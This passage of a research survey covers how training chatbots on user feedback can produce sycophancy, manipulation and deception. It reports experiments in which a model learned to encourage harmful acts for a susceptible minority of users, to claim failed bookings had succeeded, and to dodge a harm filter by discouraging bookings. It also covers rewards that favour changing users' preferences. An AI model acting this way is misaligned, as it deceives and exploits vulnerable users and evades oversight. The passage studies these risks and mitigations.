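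Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn this strategy through training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. According to the team's online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the simulated users rated responses on a 10-point scale. The researchers trained the model with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

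| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking travel or tickets | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse the user's views, however extreme |

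The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Every user in these runs rewarded them, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving exploitable feedback. The model learned to behave harmfully with those users and normally with everyone else.

The model told the groups apart using notes in its prompt about each user's history and character. In one pair of test prompts, a chef admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and advised him to assert his dominance. In further runs, where half the users were exploitable, the model could also learn to tell the groups apart by arbitrary traits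 or subtle differences in the first message, though this was sometimes harder.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored about the same on these tests as the original model. Averages over ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal behaviour that occurs with only a few users.

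The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was reliably best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is much harder for a filter to catch. For example, when a user wanted a film festival pass and the tool failed, the model warned that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

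These experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to identify and exploit a susceptible minority of users, but they do not show how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers specified how the exploitable simulated users gave feedback, and the character notes made those users unusually easy to identify. Real users also give feedback far less often than simulated ones, so a small group would have less effect on training.

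The researchers reply that their conclusion requires only a few such people to exist, and there is evidence that some do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Mehta and colleagues studied the chat logs of people who had fallen into delusional spirals with chatbots. The chatbots described users or their ideas as highly significant in 37.5% of their messages. The logs show that people can be vulnerable to this kind of talk, but not that training on user feedback produced it.

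### A reward that pays for changing the user

Users' preferences also change, partly because of what a chatbot tells them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward that follows those changes creates an incentive for a model to cause them.

Their main example is a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns −100, but it also turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. Bob honestly reports how he feels each time. If he is shown one every turn, the total reward is −100 after one turn, 0 after two and +100 after three. Leaving him alone earns nothing, so converting him earns the most reward in any conversation of three turns or more.

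A preference trajectory that adds up satisfaction turn by turn has the same form. Most methods tested on real conversations train on one answer at a time, which gives the policy less opportunity to sacrifice satisfaction now for more later. A short horizon removes some kinds of influence but not all. For example, clickbait is rewarded immediately and erodes trust only later, so a system that optimizes one step ahead will choose it even when a system with a longer horizon may not.

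Developers could instead choose which version of the user to satisfy, but each choice causes problems. If the reward depends on Bob's final opinion, the system only has to convert him once, because the converted Bob will approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to this case, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. If the reward depends on his initial opinion, the system may discourage him from changing it. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him, and would try to persuade him again if he stopped believing them.

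Even satisfying a user's initial opinion can change them in ways they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

The researchers compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. One objective they propose allows a policy only if every possible version of the user would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing.

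This argument is about incentives and uses rewards chosen to illustrate them. It does not show that current training finds such strategies. The closest experimental evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting, where users began undecided and the model learned to encourage them to take the risk because those who did gave better feedback afterwards. The team also tried training over longer conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

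Not all influence is bad. People go to teachers and therapists partly to change what they want, and Carroll and colleagues show that influence can seem welcome in a story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. A reward function therefore cannot always distinguish education from manipulation, so developers have to make that judgement themselves. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

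### Flattery from a model that knows the user

The GPT-4o episode showed that a model can be sycophantic without an elaborate strategy. Simply giving a model information about the user can make it more sycophantic, even before anyone fits a reward to that user.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot in everyday life for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and counted how often the advice failed to mention any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a memory profile distilled from the history raised this measure by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama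 4 Scout, although the conversations themselves made Llama 25% more agreeable.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional person. Because agreement is often the right response, they counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

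| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the right person | +6.97 |
| Profile of the right person, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| Profile of the right person, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
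| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile made all 14 models more likely to agree inappropriately, but the effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The small effects for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that developers can avoid most of the problem without giving up memory. Both studies changed only the models' input. A personalised reward model given a similar profile might favour inappropriate agreement when it scores answers, and training would then build that bias into the policy.

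Users' own feedback would correct the flattery only if they disliked it, and many do not. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

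Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured some of the harms of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). On the study's scales, a sycophantic answer to someone in a conflict raised their rating of its quality by 0.38 points, their likelihood of returning by 0.51 and their conviction that they were right by 1.08. It lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53. A satisfaction score would count the first two effects as success and would not measure the last.

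However, human feedback does not always favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded about 42,000 examples from three collections of human preferences and most often found the preferred and rejected answers equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

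The exceptions suggest a risk in training on users' own reactions. When people made invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge the answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points. In a dataset built from annotators in five countries, it trailed by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different conversations, but the contrast fits the worry that people judge answers to their own prompts poorly.

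Some users object to flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who lost confidence in their work after realising that ChatGPT's praise was not a real assessment, and others who worried that constant validation cuts people off from their friends. Other users valued the support and used the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. Removing all warmth would therefore harm some of the people personalisation is meant to help.

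### Poisoned feedback, private traits and quiet users

Some users may give dishonest feedback. Williams and colleagues mention users who might reward harmful answers to change how a chatbot behaves. If users share a model, this feedback affects all of them. Praise from LMSYS users who were attempting a jailbreak could have a similar effect, even if they wanted only one answer.

Personalisation somewhat limits the harm from bad feedback, because a reward fitted to one account mainly affects that account. But Zollo and colleagues expect personalised systems to use feedback from similar users, since no user supplies enough alone, and this sharing lets bad feedback spread. Developers can limit how much any account contributes to the shared part and compare unusual feedback with judgements from people they trust. A limit per account is less effective against many accounts acting together.

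Personalised systems may also infer things that users never chose to reveal. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants rated how well the models had guessed their political views from two weeks of ordinary messages. GPT 4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. When a model guessed correctly, its explanations of political topics moved closer to the user's views. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models inferred personality traits from 15-turn conversations.

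PLUS could encourage guesses about sensitive traits, because its summariser gets a higher reward for including any detail that helps to predict a user's choice. If the user's religion or illness helps, training will favour a summary that mentions it. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training. This removes what users state openly, but a model may still be able to infer a trait from harmless details.

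A fitted reward also adapts slowly to users who give little feedback. In the shrinkage example, suppose a user's taste is 1 point, or two standard deviations, from the average. After one remark, the blended estimate is still off by 0.8 points on average, so the user gets nearly the same service as everyone else. After 20 remarks, the error falls to 0.17 points. The estimate is sensible given so little evidence, but unusual users must complain repeatedly to get what typical users get at once. If the shared average counts every remark equally, frequent complainers also have more influence on the service that quiet users receive. Counting each user once would remove that extra influence, but unusual users would still have to complain repeatedly.

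Asking the user a few well-chosen questions could help more than waiting for complaints. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe a reward that combines basic functions shared by all users, using separate weights for each person. Their method chooses the questions whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about those weights. A few answers are then enough to learn much about a person's taste, provided it is some mixture of other people's tastes.

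### Limiting the personal part

One way to limit these risks is to keep a shared reward and cap how far the personal part can change it:

reward = shared reward + personal part, with the personal part kept between −0.5 and +0.5

Suppose a transplant patient asks whether to skip a dose of medicine. The shared reward is 2 for an answer that urges them to call their doctor and −1 for one that tells them to trust their gut. The personal part can narrow this 3-point gap by at most 1, so the safe answer always scores higher. But if the short egg answer leads the long one by only 0.4, the personal part can reverse their order to match the user's taste.

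The same cap can also stop the personal part from correcting the averaged reward's mistakes. In the Pell Grant example, the capped personal part could never reverse the 1.4-point error, however often a poorer student complained. The cap would also do little against mild flattery, because a slightly flattering answer may score nearly as well as a frank one on the shared reward. A single cap for everything is therefore a poor design. Developers could allow wide variation in style and in which facts to emphasise, but very little in what the model presents as true or safe.

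Fixed safety rules can reject an answer whatever its score. Williams and colleagues' filter, for example, stopped the lies about bookings but not the subtler discouragement that replaced them. Rules work best against harms that a judge can recognise in a single answer. In discussing UPSHIFT, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that users may prefer sycophancy, unwarranted confidence or unsafe content, and that developers should not optimise for such preferences unconditionally.

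Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the simpler restriction of leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Of the types of context they tested, the profile had the largest effect. The system would have to recognise such tasks, though, and conversation history can increase agreement even without a profile.

Developers can also write principles for interpreting feedback. For example, a complaint about tone should change the tone but not the facts, and a complaint about a proper refusal should not count against the refusal. The correction of refusal labels in WildReward showed how much such a principle can matter.

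The wording of the principles needs testing too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 desirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with each set of rules and, for comparison, with an opposite set. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was more common under the original rules for all 20 values, by an average of 3 percentage points. The largest difference was 6 points, for supportiveness. For randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

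Another weakness, which user control addresses, is that people usually cannot see what a system has concluded about them. Meta's *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that keep an explicit memory for each user and ask for clarification before acting on ambiguous requests. Nam and colleagues propose showing users their PLUS summaries and letting them edit or remove details. Nobody can read UPSHIFT's direction this way because it is a list of numbers, but a developer could let users adjust its strength or turn it off.

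An editable summary protects privacy, lets users correct mistakes, and lets quiet users state a preference once instead of complaining repeatedly. It protects less well against flattery. A user could delete a line such as "prefers reassurance to criticism", but most people in the three-chatbot experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, and many of them might keep that line.
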